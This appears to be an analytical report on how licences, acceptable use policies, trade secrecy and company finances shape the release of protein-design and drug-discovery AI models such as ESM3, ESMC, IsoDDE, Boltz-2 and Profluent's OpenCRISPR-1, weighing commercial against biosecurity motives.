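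Some licence terms protect the developer's revenue. These include bans on commercial use, on building competing models and on distillation (training a new model to imitate an existing one by using its outputs), as well as requirements to credit the developer. Bans on harmful use protect the public. Registration, monitoring and the right to close an account can serve either purpose, depending on what the company looks for.

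### EvolutionaryScale's free licences

EvolutionaryScale first released the small ESM3 model under its Community License Agreement, which mostly protected its business. The company barred commercial use of the model, its outputs and anything derived from those outputs. So a university could not, for example, design an enzyme with ESM3 and then help a company sell it.

A separate clause barred users from applying ESM3 to the discovery or development of "any drug, medication or pharmaceutical of any kind". It also barred earlier steps, such as finding a biological target and identifying, choosing between or improving promising molecules. The clause had no exception for academics, so a university laboratory with no commercial plans could not use ESM3 to look for a malaria drug. The most likely explanation is that EvolutionaryScale was reserving its most valuable market, since companies often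 take over academic work on medicines. A safety reason is hard to see, because this work is no more dangerous than other protein design, which the licence allowed.

The company also forbade users to train similar models on ESM3's outputs. Such a ban can have a safety purpose when access to the original model is restricted, because someone who copied its abilities into a new model would escape the owner's controls. That purpose doesn't apply to a model that anyone could already download.

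Users could, however, train ESM3 further and share the result with other non-commercial users. The licence's own terms therefore blocked a rival structure predictor but not a version of ESM3 retrained on viruses. The only restriction on such a version was in the company's separate acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporated. On the download page, EvolutionaryScale summarised the licence as five bans, none of which concerned biological harm.

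By January 2025 EvolutionaryScale had moved to its Cambrian licences, which had somewhat looser terms. The Cambrian Non-Commercial licence covered the small ESM3 and the 600-million-parameter ESMC, and it still banned commercial use. The company's summary of that licence no longer listed drug development or the training of similar models among the bans, though the summary may be incomplete.

The Cambrian Open licence, for the 300-million-parameter ESMC, allowed commercial use, but EvolutionaryScale required users to display "Built with ESM" on any product or website that incorporated the model. If they used the model to help create, identify or improve a drug candidate, they had to label the candidate "Generated with ESM", including in public disclosures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Anyone who distributed a model derived from ESMC had to begin its name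 with "ESM".

Advertising is a more convincing reason than safety for EvolutionaryScale's labelling clause, because a drug company that complied would be promoting EvolutionaryScale to the rest of the industry. A label showing where a molecule came from could help safety investigators trace it, but the clause applied to medicines and drug discovery, and someone making a toxin would not apply for FDA approval.

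### What paying changed

Drug developers could avoid most of these limits by paying. EvolutionaryScale's *Inference Clickthrough License Agreement* covered paid use of hosted models. Its "Permitted Purpose" included drug discovery, identifying targets and promising molecules, selecting candidates and improving leads, which are almost exactly the activities the Community License had ruled out.

The table applies the payment test to each kind of clause. EvolutionaryScale's free terms come from several agreements, which differed by model and between downloads and hosted access.

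| Clause | Free terms | Paid terms | Does paying lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial use | Applied to ESM3 and ESMC 600M | Absent | Yes |
| Ban on drug discovery | Applied to the small ESM3 in 2024 | Absent; drug discovery is a listed purpose | Yes |
| "Generated with ESM" label | Applied to ESMC 300M | Absent | Yes |
| Company's right to train on what users submit | Applied to hosted access | Absent | Yes |
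| Duty to delete outputs if the company ends the agreement | Applied to ESMC 300M | Absent; customers keep their outputs | Yes |
| Ban on training rival models | Applied to the small ESM3 in 2024 and to hosted access | Present | No |
| Ban on "dangerous, harmful" use | Present | Present | No |
| Duty to disclose work on "sequences of concern" | Present | Present | No |

The labelling duty is the clearest example of a commercial restriction, because companies could pay to avoid it. A company could download ESMC 300M for free and label its drug candidates, or pay to use the same model, with the same capabilities, through Amazon SageMaker without having to label them.

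In its *Terms of Use* (2025), EvolutionaryScale claimed a perpetual right to use and commercialise whatever free users of its hosted service submitted. It also reserved the right to train its own models on their inputs and outputs. A drug company would be unlikely to send its secret molecules to a service on those terms, and the paid agreement had no such clause.

EvolutionaryScale barred even paying customers from developing models that "compete with EvolutionaryScale", from training a distilled model to avoid further fees, and from improving any other general biological model. These bans look commercial too, since a company that charges for each use has no reason to let a customer build a replacement for the price of a few thousand queries. Under the payment test, a commercial clause can therefore look like a safety clause. The coverage test helps to correct this error, because the bans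 applied whether or not the new model would be dangerous. They may still have had a safety benefit, since a distilled copy of ESMC 6B would have been outside the company's control.

The clauses on harmful use also stayed in force for paying customers, as we would expect if EvolutionaryScale meant them as safety measures. But the company lost almost no business by keeping them, because few drug companies would refuse to sign a promise not to do anything dangerous.

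The paid agreement's termination terms are harder to reconcile with a strong safety motive. If the company ended the agreement because of a breach, the customer had to stop using the models but could keep and use the outputs. Drug developers need that assurance before spending ten years on a molecule. However, the agreement made no exception for a customer whose breach was designing something harmful.

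### What the acceptable use policy forbade

All these agreements incorporated EvolutionaryScale's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which took effect on 26 June, the day after the company announced ESM3. Three of its provisions could apply to biological harm:

- Users had to disclose any "Sequence of Concern" use, and the company could limit their access in response.
- They could not use the service or its outputs in any way that was "dangerous, harmful, or otherwise objectionable", as determined by EvolutionaryScale "in its sole discretion".
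- They could not use either in "high-risk activities", including those where failure could lead to death, injury or environmental damage.

The policy never mentions pathogens, toxins or biological weapons, and it doesn't define "Sequence of Concern". In biosecurity the phrase usually means a genetic or protein sequence that contributes to toxicity or to an organism's ability to cause disease. EvolutionaryScale asked users to disclose work on these sequences but did not ban it, which is reasonable, because people who develop vaccines and antitoxins need to study them.

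Much of the rest reads like a standard online-service policy adapted in a hurry. Empty brackets stand where the link to the terms of use should be. The ban on high-risk activities resembles clauses that protect software companies from liability when customers use their products to run dangerous machinery. Applied literally to proteins, it might forbid drug development, since a failed drug can kill, yet EvolutionaryScale sold access for that purpose. The policy also forbids copying or modifying the company's services, while the Cambrian Open licence allows people to copy and modify ESMC 300M. Under that licence the stricter term prevails, so on a literal reading the permission to copy had no effect. A court would probably avoid that result, but the conflict suggests that nobody compared the two documents closely.

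EvolutionaryScale may not have needed to mention biological weapons, because making them is already a serious crime and its policy forbade unlawful use. Drug development is legal, so a company that wants to prevent it needs an explicit clause. Counting clauses can therefore mislead readers about a company's priorities. But the same policy named denial-of-service attacks (flooding a computer system until it fails) and unauthorised access to computer systems, which are also crimes in many countries, so illegality alone does not explain why it left out biological weapons.

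The duty to disclose sequences of concern is the best evidence that EvolutionaryScale took biosecurity seriously. An ordinary software policy wouldn't include it, so someone who knew the field probably asked for it. It applied to paying and non-paying users, and it gave the company a reason to question them. The data exclusion in the small ESM3 also suggests concern about misuse. However, the disclosure duty can't explain the bans on commercial use and drug discovery.

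### How the terms changed under Biohub

Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 27 May, forbids users to "identify or reconstruct sequences of concern or restricted biological agents" or to do any work related to biological or chemical weapons. Users also may not violate biosecurity standards, try to get around safety controls or combine outputs with other tools for a forbidden purpose. Biohub may monitor use, investigate violations and suspend access. The policy does not ban commercial use or the training of rival models.

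The policy's ban on identifying sequences of concern is too broad, because it makes no exception for defensive work such as using ESMC to recognise disguised toxins in DNA orders. Biohub does acknowledge on its code page that people may have good reasons to study such proteins, and it lets them request wider access to the hosted platform, where it screens queries.

The new policy has less legal force over people who download the weights, which Biohub released under the MIT licence. On the code page, Biohub adds "Please follow our Acceptable Use Policy", and its model card for the largest ESMC lists anything the policy prohibits as an out-of-scope or unauthorised use. Biohub could argue that users accept the policy by using its models, but a user could reply that the MIT licence has no such condition. Someone who gets a copy of the weights from a colleague may never see the policy.

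Biohub's lawyers wrote its terms two years after EvolutionaryScale's, when AI developers had given more thought to biological risk. As a charity that had given up commercial clauses, Biohub also had room to make the safety clauses more prominent. Its more specific biological terms therefore don't show that it cares more about misuse than EvolutionaryScale did.

### Licences for other protein models

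Other companies also separate academic users from commercial ones. Generate Biomedicines released Chroma, a model that designs protein structures, in November 2023. It made the code open source but offered the weights free only to academic researchers and non-profit organisations (Generate:Biomedicines, 2023). Users needed a key to download the weights, and businesses had to contact the company's licensing address. Generate might have vetted those businesses carefully or simply quoted them a price, so the payment test is inconclusive here. But the company restricted access by type of organisation, and a model is no less dangerous in a university than in a company.

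Profluent released the 1-billion-parameter ProGen3 under a standard licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes licences mainly for creative work such as texts and pictures. The licence bars commercial use and requires users to credit the developer and share any adapted version on the same terms. It has no clause about biology. In its website terms of January 2025, however, Profluent (2025) let people use the outputs of its online tools commercially if they gave credit. EvolutionaryScale's terms for free hosted use, from the same month, barred commercial use of outputs.

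In November 2025 Profluent released another model family, E1, with up to 600 million parameters. Profluent (2025) made all three sizes free for research and business, and reported that they outperformed ESM-2 and ESMC models of similar size. E1 represents proteins, as ESMC does, while ProGen3 generates them. The tighter terms on ProGen3 did little for safety, even if Profluent chose them because generating proteins is more dangerous. A would-be attacker could download the 1-billion-parameter ProGen3 as easily as E1.

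Competition better explains why Profluent released E1 free for commercial use. Profluent described E1 as a "drop-in replacement" for the ESM models. At the time, businesses still couldn't use the downloadable ESMC 600M without breaking its licence, so a free alternative could draw users away from EvolutionaryScale. Profluent's main products were its generative models and the proteins it designed with them. Anyone who takes a licence can use one of those proteins, the gene editor OpenCRISPR-1, commercially for free.

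| Model and date | Licence for the weights | Commercial use | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 2022 | MIT | Allowed | Keep the copyright notice |
| Chroma, 2023 | Chroma Parameters License | By separate agreement | Free to academics and non-profits; key needed to download |
| ESM3 1.4B, June 2024 | Community License | Barred | No drug discovery; no similar models trained on outputs; acceptable use policy |
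| ESMC 300M, December 2024 | Cambrian Open | Allowed | "Built with ESM" and "Generated with ESM" labels; acceptable use policy |
| ESMC 600M, December 2024 | Cambrian Non-Commercial | Barred | "Built with ESM" label |
| ESMC 6B, December 2024 | None, because the company withheld the weights | Allowed for a fee through SageMaker | No competing or distilled models; acceptable use policy |
| ProGen3 1B, 2025 | Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Barred | Credit the developer; share adaptations on the same terms |
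| Profluent-E1, November 2025 | Profluent's own click-through licence | Allowed | Code under the Apache licence |
| ESMC, all sizes, May 2026 | MIT | Allowed | Keep the copyright notice; request to follow Biohub's policy |
| ESMFold2, May 2026 | MIT | Allowed | Separate notices for other developers' software |

### Whom a non-commercial licence stops

A non-commercial licence can deter drug companies, but it won't stop someone who plans to poison people. A drug company has lawyers, assets and a reputation, and it can't risk building a medicine on a model it had no right to use. Someone planning a poisoning has already decided to break a much more serious law.

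A poisoner might not breach EvolutionaryScale's non-commercial clause. The company defined non-commercial purposes as those not aimed at "commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which covers a terrorist who wants no money. It also counted government bodies as non-commercial, which on its face would include a state weapons laboratory. Such users would still violate the acceptable use policy and, in some cases, export law.

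One reply is that registration creates a record. The hosting site could link each completed form for the small ESM3 to an account. If the police later suspected someone, a false entry might help show what that person intended. A careless or nervous person might also give up when faced with the form.

The record would have been incomplete, though, even if everyone told the truth. The Community License let a user pass the model to another non-commercial user as long as a copy of the agreement went with it, and the recipient didn't have to register. A developer can also ask for registration without banning commercial use, so this reply supports registration but not the ban.

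A breach gives the company grounds to act, which works well for hosted models. Under its 2025 terms, EvolutionaryScale could close a free account for any reason and had the sole right to decide whether a user had broken the rules. For downloaded weights, the company can end the permission but can't remove the file. The Community License had no general termination clause. The Cambrian Open licence added one and required users to delete the model after a breach, but neither licence gave the company a right to inspect anyone's computers or records to check compliance. A court order could still help against a known offender or get a website to take down a copy.

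The ban on offering a model's outputs as a service may do more for safety than the rest of the non-commercial terms. Running a protein model takes some skill, and a business that offered one through a simple web page would open it to people who lack that skill. The ban may therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities to less skilled users. The effect is probably small when other models of similar strength can be used commercially, and a university can still build an easy interface if it doesn't charge for it. EvolutionaryScale's own hosted service also made its models easier to use, though the company could see who was using them.

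A company might also defend its fees as a way to pay for safety. Removing hazardous data, testing models and checking users cost money, and a start-up without a rich patron has to earn it. A non-commercial licence could then help make the model safer even though it doesn't stop attackers. But fees also pay for salaries, computers and investors' returns, and none of these agreements reserves any of the money for safety work. The argument would be stronger if the company published its safety spending and showed that this depended on licence income. Even then, it would explain why the company charged businesses but not why it stopped academics from looking for drugs.

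### What licence texts leave out

A licence doesn't show whether the company enforced it. EvolutionaryScale might have closed accounts every week over dangerous queries, or never checked any queries. It might also have ignored small commercial breaches by start-ups that could become customers. An outsider would need to see warning letters, account closures and refusals to learn which clauses mattered in practice, and companies rarely publish these.

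Chai Discovery, a start-up that makes the structure-prediction model Chai-1, issued its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) about ten weeks after EvolutionaryScale's. It lists the same four kinds of forbidden drug work as the ESM3 licence, in the same order and almost the same words. Both companies forbade people to use outputs to "train, optimize, improve or otherwise influence the functionality or performance" of other models. Chai applied this to any neural network with more than 10,000 parameters, which includes nearly every modern one. Its policy bans illegal use, malicious use and attempts to get around safety filters, but doesn't mention biological weapons.

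EvolutionaryScale and Chai may have used the same law firm, or one may have copied from the other, or both from an older document. A copied clause is weaker evidence of what worried a company's own managers. Copying could also explain why biological terms are missing, since a template for commercial software would not have included them. Still, both companies kept the drug clauses, which they could easily have deleted if nobody had wanted them. Chai's policy has no equivalent of EvolutionaryScale's duty to disclose sequences of concern, so that duty is less likely to have come from a shared template.

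Companies can also restrict a model without written terms. EvolutionaryScale could turn down a scientist who applied to its hosted service, and Profluent can choose its partners for ProGen3, without publishing the reasons. If either refused someone because of a worrying request, the refusal would be better evidence of a safety motive than any licence clause, but outsiders would probably never hear of it. A drug developer that shares its model with nobody needs no public licence, so for a company like Isomorphic Labs, the commercial evidence has to come from its funding, its partnerships and what it stands to lose by publishing.

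## Company finances and trade secrecy

Investors put $2.1 billion into Isomorphic Labs in May 2026, although it has no approved drug and sells no software to the public. They were betting that its AI system will find valuable medicines. How much the company would lose by publishing that system depends on how it expects to earn money.

### How the companies earn money

An AI drug-discovery company can develop its own drugs, design molecules for a pharmaceutical company, or charge people to use its software. A drug of its own usually earns nothing until a regulator approves it or a larger company buys the rights. A pharmaceutical partner typically pays some money upfront, more when a molecule passes agreed stages (milestone payments), and a share of any sales (royalties).

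The contracts in Generate Biomedicines' prospectus show how uneven partnership income is. Amgen paid $50 million upfront under a December 2021 agreement and another $5 million when it added a sixth target. For each of the six programmes, Generate could receive up to $160 million for trial progress and approvals, up to $210 million for sales, and royalties. Novartis paid $50 million upfront under a 2024 agreement and promised up to $1 billion in milestone payments. If every programme succeeded, the two partners would owe about $3.2 billion in milestone payments. Generate had received $5 million of that, less than 0.2%, by February 2026. Amgen can end its agreement on 30 days' notice.

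Publishing a model would damage some kinds of income more than others.

| Source of income | What the customer pays for | Likely effect of publishing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Software fees | Use of the model | Severe, because customers with their own computers could stop paying |
| Partnerships | Molecules for chosen targets, and the staff and laboratories that find them | Moderate, because partners could do more of the work themselves and bargain for lower fees |
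| The company's own drugs | An approved medicine | Small for a drug already patented, larger for drugs that nobody has found yet |

Publishing a model could hurt a drug developer even if it never meant to sell the model. Generate Biomedicines, for example, used models to tighten the binding of GB-0895, an asthma antibody that blocks the protein TSLP. The company estimates that GB-0895 binds TSLP about 20 times more tightly than tezepelumab, an approved antibody against the same target, and hopes that patients will need only two injections a year. GSK, Apogee and others are testing their own long-acting TSLP antibodies. If Generate published its models, these competitors could try them on their own candidates.

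A patent on GB-0895 might not stop competitors from developing a different antibody against the same target. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Amgen's attempt to patent a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies defined by what they do. After that ruling, a company can more easily patent specific antibodies it has made than all antibodies that block a certain target. A tool for finding other antibodies against the same target is therefore worth keeping from competitors.

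Secrecy can make financial sense even when the amounts at stake aren't large. In a hypothetical case, publishing its models would reduce a company's chance of signing one more contract, with $50 million upfront, from 60% to 40%. The expected loss is $10 million, before counting any milestones. Publishing can also attract recruits and bring free improvements from outsiders, but these benefits would have to be worth more than the loss. A company with no interest in biosecurity could therefore keep its models private for financial reasons alone.

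### Patents for molecules, secrecy for models

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, normally for 20 years from the application, in return for publishing how it works. A trade secret has no time limit and requires no publication. However, the protection ends once the information becomes public, and it doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same information independently.

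Patents suit drug molecules because a company can't sell a medicine and keep it secret. Regulators examine it, and competitors can buy a dose and analyse it. Without a patent or some other legal protection, those competitors could then sell copies without paying for the research. Generate expects its main family of patents on GB-0895 to last until 2043.

Patents have drawbacks for protecting AI models. A competitor could use a patented training method on its own computers without the patent owner finding out. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so everyone in the field could read how the method works. US courts also restrict patents on abstract ideas, which can include algorithms. Generate Biomedicines tells investors that it relies heavily on keeping its source code and know-how confidential, especially where it does not consider patents "appropriate or obtainable".

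Generate owns or licenses 11 families of patents and applications on its machine-learning platform (a family covers one invention in several countries). But a company can describe a method in a patent application and still withhold the weights and much of the data, and the method is less useful to others without them.

To keep legal protection for a trade secret, the owner must take reasonable steps to guard it. Generate Biomedicines has a policy of requiring employees, partners and consultants to sign confidentiality agreements, and it uses physical and technical security measures. A company afraid that a terrorist might steal its model would take many of the same precautions, so it is hard to tell from tight security alone whether a company's motive is commercial or safety-related.

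Safety researchers worry that nobody can take back model weights once they are published. A company that depends on trade secrets has a similar worry, because one leak could permanently destroy a secret. Generate warns investors that some of its former employees now work for possible competitors, and that it can be hard to prove that someone has taken a trade secret.

### Isomorphic's results without a method

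Isomorphic's best-known earlier model is AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Google DeepMind. Fortune (2024) reported that the model could predict how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and ligands (molecules that bind to proteins, including many drugs), which its predecessor could not. When AlphaFold 3 launched in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a free website and only for non-commercial work. Google DeepMind published the code that November but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied, and still barred commercial use.

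IsoDDE, Isomorphic's newer system, is closed to academics as well. In its announcement of 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) made these claims for it:

- On the hardest part of a benchmark called Runs N' Poses, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. This part tests how well a model predicts the way molecules bind to proteins when the examples are very unlike its training data.
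- On 334 difficult antibody cases, it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model.
- On three public tests of how strongly molecules bind, it beat all other deep-learning methods. It could also beat physics-based simulations, which need a structure measured in the laboratory as a starting point.
- Given only the amino acid sequence of a protein called cereblon, it found both the well-known binding site and a hidden one that other scientists had recently discovered.

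Some of these claims are less impressive than they appear. IsoDDE can't have succeeded in more than 100% of the antibody cases, so a ratio of 19.8 means that Boltz-2, the open model, succeeded in about 5% at most. The ratio is large partly because Boltz-2 nearly always failed. The cereblon result reproduced a discovery that other scientists had already made in the laboratory.

Outsiders can't run IsoDDE to check the figures Isomorphic Labs reports for it. The public record for the company's 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), contains one PDF and no code or weights. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, noted that the company had disclosed little about the system's design or training. Isomorphic could compare IsoDDE with Boltz-2 because Boltz-2 is public, but Boltz-2's developers can't run IsoDDE to repeat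 the comparison.

Scientists still took the results seriously. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia biologist, told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by the predictions for molecules very different from the training data, and inferred that Isomorphic must have "done something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, was less sure where the improvement came from. He pointed out that Isomorphic had tried extensively to work with drug companies and potentially get access to their private structural data, so outsiders don't know how much any extra data helped. Morehead, in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, wrote only that IsoDDE "purportedly" surpasses AlphaFold 3.

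How much Isomorphic would lose by explaining the improvement depends on its source. If the company found a better algorithm, a detailed paper could let competitors catch up within months. If the improvement came from private data, competitors who read the paper would still lack that data, so Isomorphic could describe the method with less commercial risk while withholding the weights. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, and the company has no plans to reveal more.

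Publishing results without a method makes commercial sense because drug companies, investors and possible recruits can see what Isomorphic claims to be able to do, while competitors learn little about how to copy it. Three months after publishing its results, Isomorphic Labs (2026) cited them when it announced new funding. The investment firm Thrive Capital led the round, and other investors included Google's parent company Alphabet, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund. Isomorphic said it would spend the money on developing IsoDDE, moving its drug programmes towards the clinic and hiring. It described its approach as having "proprietary AI and data at the core", and its investors would have good reason to object if it gave these away.

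Isomorphic's partners have so far committed much less money than its investors. In January 2024 the company announced that Eli Lilly would pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones, and Novartis $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones. The May 2026 announcement names Johnson & Johnson as a partner but gives no terms. The two known upfront payments total $82.5 million, about 4% of what investors provided in 2026. Isomorphic needs to sign more partners and keep its existing ones, which is easier if they can't get the same predictions elsewhere.

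These finances were probably enough to explain the secrecy around IsoDDE, even without any concern about misuse. A safety reason is also plausible, because a system that finds hidden binding sites and predicts strong binding might help someone design a poison, but the February announcement doesn't give one. It is unknown whether a safety reason would have been enough by itself.

### Generate's public model and private platform

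Generate Biomedicines' finances are easier to examine because it has sold shares to the public. It lost $181.4 million in 2024 and $223.0 million in 2025, and ended 2025 with $221.5 million in cash and securities. Before the share sale, its management and its auditor both concluded that there was "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business. The sale brought in $374 million after the banks' fees.

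Investors in Generate Bio's IPO were paying mostly for its future prospects. Bloomberg's *Flagship-Backed Generate Bio Seeks $425 Million in US IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $2.2 billion if the shares sold for $17 each. They sold for $16, which implies about $2.1 billion. Its cash and securities at the end of 2025 and the money from the sale add up to about $0.6 billion, so roughly $1.5 billion of the value rested on its drugs, partnerships and technology. The asthma antibody, which is in late-stage trials, may account for much of this. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1.5 billion depends on keeping the models private.

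In 2023 Generate Biomedicines published one important model, Chroma, with weights free only for academics and non-profits. In its prospectus, the company calls Chroma a "public example" and says its internal models have advanced substantially beyond it. Generate trained Chroma on public databases of protein structures. It also trains its internal models on data from its own experiments, including images of frozen proteins from four electron microscopes. Generate made more than 500 high-resolution maps this way in 2025. It reports that as few as 250 of its own antibody maps measurably improved predictions of a loop that is especially hard to model.

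Generate published a model that a well-funded competitor could have nearly matched using public data, and withheld the ones that depend on private experiments. A company protecting its commercial interests would be expected to do this. A safety team would want to know which models are best at designing toxins or altering viruses, and could not determine that just from whether the training data were public or private. However, the withheld models are also newer and more capable, so a cautious developer might have made the same choice.

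Generate Biomedicines also kept some of its scientific results unpublished. It believes it designed antibodies from scratch for chosen sites on a target several years before anyone published such a result. Outsiders can't verify this. If it is true, Generate gave up credit for an important discovery, which makes sense if its lead was worth more than the recognition.

Generate's clearest commercial argument against openness is its warning about open-source software. Some open-source licences require anyone who modifies the code and distributes the result to publish their changes. If Generate combined such code with its own in certain ways, it might have to release its source code. It warns that competitors could then "create similar products with lower development effort and time", and that it could lose sales.

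Generate's contracts would complicate any decision to publish. It promised Amgen not to develop, or enable anyone else to develop, certain competing products against the same targets for certain periods. Releasing a general-purpose model probably wouldn't break that promise, but a careful lawyer might ask for Amgen's consent first. Generate may use some of Novartis's know-how to train its platform, but the licence covers only developing and using that platform. Generate also licenses rights to parts of its AI models from Flagship, its founder, so it might not be free to publish some of them.

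The AI risks that Generate Biomedicines describes to investors include errors, bias, hacking, new regulation and damage to its reputation, but not biosecurity. The company uses "bad actors" to mean people who steal data and intellectual property. It also gives no biosecurity reason for secrecy when it discusses its trade secrets or its platform.

### Chai, Boltz and the price of openness

Some companies, including Chai Discovery and Boltz, have published valuable models and still attracted funding. Because publishing a model doesn't always ruin a company, a decision to keep one secret could be evidence of concern about misuse.

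Chai released Chai-1, which predicts protein structures, in September 2024. It first restricted commercial use of the downloadable model, then moved it to the Apache licence, which allows businesses to use it freely. In June 2025 Chai announced Chai-2, which designs antibodies, and offered it only to selected users. That December it announced $130 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.3 billion. Publishing Chai-1 evidently didn't deter investors, though they may have been paying for the newer and more valuable Chai-2, which Chai had kept closed.

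Boltz is a better test because it has published its main models, including Boltz-2, under the MIT licence, so drug companies can download and use them for free. Boltz describes itself as a public benefit company, the for-profit form that EvolutionaryScale also chose, although Scientific American calls it a non-profit. In January 2026, Boltz announced $28 million of funding and a paid service for running its models. Customers could run Boltz-2 themselves, so they pay for convenience, computing power and additional tools.

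Isomorphic raised 75 times as much four months later. Openness can't explain all of that difference, since Isomorphic is older, has Alphabet's backing and is developing its own drugs. But the comparison suggests how much money a company can raise by promising investors something nobody else has. A software business built on free models may be viable even if it is never worth as much as a successful drug.

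Generate's history also suggests that a company can publish a model without ruining its business. Novartis signed its agreement ten months after Chroma appeared in *Nature*, and investors bought $400 million of shares in 2026. Chroma was an older model, released with limits on who could use the weights, and publishing it may have helped both deals by demonstrating the company's skill.

Companies can evidently afford to publish a model they have already surpassed, or one that brings customers to something they sell. There is much less evidence on whether investor-funded drug developers can afford to publish their best model, and Boltz's business is too young to settle the question. Secrecy is financially safer for Isomorphic, but publishing an older version or more of its method would not necessarily be disastrous.

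The open licence for Boltz-2 also benefits Boltz's competitors. A company that keeps its own models private can study Boltz-2, borrow its ideas and combine them with private data, while Boltz gets nothing comparable in return. Each company therefore has a reason to let others publish, even if all of them would benefit from shared models.

### What a prospectus can prove

A company takes a greater legal risk when it writes to investors than when it writes a blog post. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration document, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact. They can also sue if the document left out an important fact that the law required, or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

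Government approval gives limited assurance that a prospectus is accurate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Effectiveness* (2026) allowed Generate Biomedicines' sale to go ahead on 26 February. The company had to state on the cover of its prospectus that the regulator had not decided whether the contents were true or complete. The threat of lawsuits, along with auditors and banks that can also be sued, puts most of the pressure on the company to be accurate.

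The threat of lawsuits makes some statements more reliable than others. The losses are audited, and Amgen and Novartis would notice if Generate misdescribed their contracts. The statement that the internal models are well ahead of Chroma is specific to Generate, and investors could complain if it were false. The warning about open-source licences deserves less weight, because many software companies publish nearly the same one. Lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, since a warning can protect the company later and has little downside.

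Together, Generate's disclosures are strong evidence that the company knew it had a large financial interest in secrecy, but they don't show that it would have published its models without that interest.

The lack of a safety reason is much weaker evidence, because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people other than the investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on its probability and size. Suppose a company's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that costs society $100 billion. The expected harm to the public is $1 million a year. If courts could make the company pay at most $500 million, its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that loses $223 million. Its lawyers could reasonably leave the danger out of the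 prospectus even if its scientists were worried about it.

A company would find it harder to leave an expensive safety policy out of its prospectus. Investors would probably want to know if it had turned down a major partnership because it feared misuse, or had weakened its main product by removing hazardous data. A prospectus that mentions no such sacrifice is therefore some evidence that the company hadn't made a large one, though it could still have taken cheaper precautions.

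Isomorphic is privately owned and has not had to publish a prospectus. By law it still may not defraud its investors, but it can give them detailed information in confidence. If the company sells shares to the public in the United States, it will have to describe its losses, its main contracts and its dependence on trade secrets. Outsiders could then check whether its agreements with partners or data suppliers prevent it from publishing IsoDDE.

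## Publishing designed molecules while keeping the model

A company that depends on trade secrets can still publish individual molecules, because a protein's sequence doesn't reveal how to design another. In April 2024 Profluent published OpenCRISPR-1, a gene-editing protein it had designed with its language models, and offered free licences to businesses, but it kept the models private.

### How Profluent designed and tested OpenCRISPR-1

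Bacteria use CRISPR systems to fight viruses. In the system that scientists use most, a protein called Cas9 carries a strand of guide RNA and cuts DNA where the sequence matches the guide. Scientists can direct the same protein to almost any gene by changing the guide. The standard version, SpCas9, comes from the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*. It sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong places, which is a serious problem in a medicine.

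*OpenCRISPR-1* (Evangelou, 2024) describes how Profluent's scientists searched 26 trillion letters of microbial DNA and found more than a million sets of CRISPR genes, a collection they named the CRISPR-Cas Atlas. They then trained ProGen2, a general protein language model, further on the Atlas so that it would generate CRISPR proteins. The model generated four million sequences, which were 4.8 times as diverse as the natural proteins in the Atlas, measured by the number of distinct groups they formed.

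The team trained a model on the Atlas's 238,917 Cas9 proteins to find a replacement for SpCas9, according to Profluent's *Editing the Human Genome with AI* (2024). They tested 209 designs in human cells. Of these, 131 were active, and the best became OpenCRISPR-1. It is 403 mutations away from SpCas9 and 182 from the closest natural protein in the Atlas.

OpenCRISPR-1 edited a median of 55.7% of the DNA copies at the intended sites, compared with 48.3% for SpCas9. At unintended sites it edited 0.32%, compared with 6.1% for SpCas9, a reduction of about 95%. Other scientists had already engineered more accurate versions of SpCas9, which makes this accuracy less remarkable. Ali Madani, Profluent's chief executive, told Evangelou that the result was reminiscent of those versions.

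Ruffolo, Nayfach and colleagues (2025) published the work in Nature that July, as *Design of highly functional genome editors by modelling CRISPR-Cas sequences*. They had added a genome-wide search for unintended cuts, which found significantly fewer with OpenCRISPR-1 than with SpCas9, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Profluent Publishes AI-Designed Genome Editor in Nature, Releases Largest CRISPR Dataset*. Antibodies in human blood serum also reacted less strongly to it. That is encouraging for a possible medicine, but a serum test can't show how patients' immune systems would respond to treatment.

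### What Profluent released, and when

At launch, Profluent released the protein's sequence and a matching guide RNA. The company wrote on its request form, *OpenCRISPR*, that it had open-sourced "a single gene editing molecule" but had "not open-sourced the model itself."

That statement may now be out of date. In July 2025 Profluent announced that it would open the Atlas, and BiopharmaTrend reported that the weights of the specialised CRISPR models were available on Zenodo, an archive for research files. One of Profluent's deposits there, Ruffolo (2025), *Modeling code for design and prediction of Cas9-like proteins*, is 7.9 megabytes. That is too small to hold such weights, so they would have to be in a separate deposit.

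| Part of the project | At launch, April 2024 | After the Nature paper, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCRISPR-1 and its guide RNA | Public | Public, with ready-made DNA for laboratories |
| ProGen2, the general model | Already public | Public |
| CRISPR-Cas Atlas | Private | Public |
| Modelling code | Not in the release | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Specialised CRISPR models | Private | Reportedly public |
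| Largest ProGen3 model | Not yet announced | Selected partners only |

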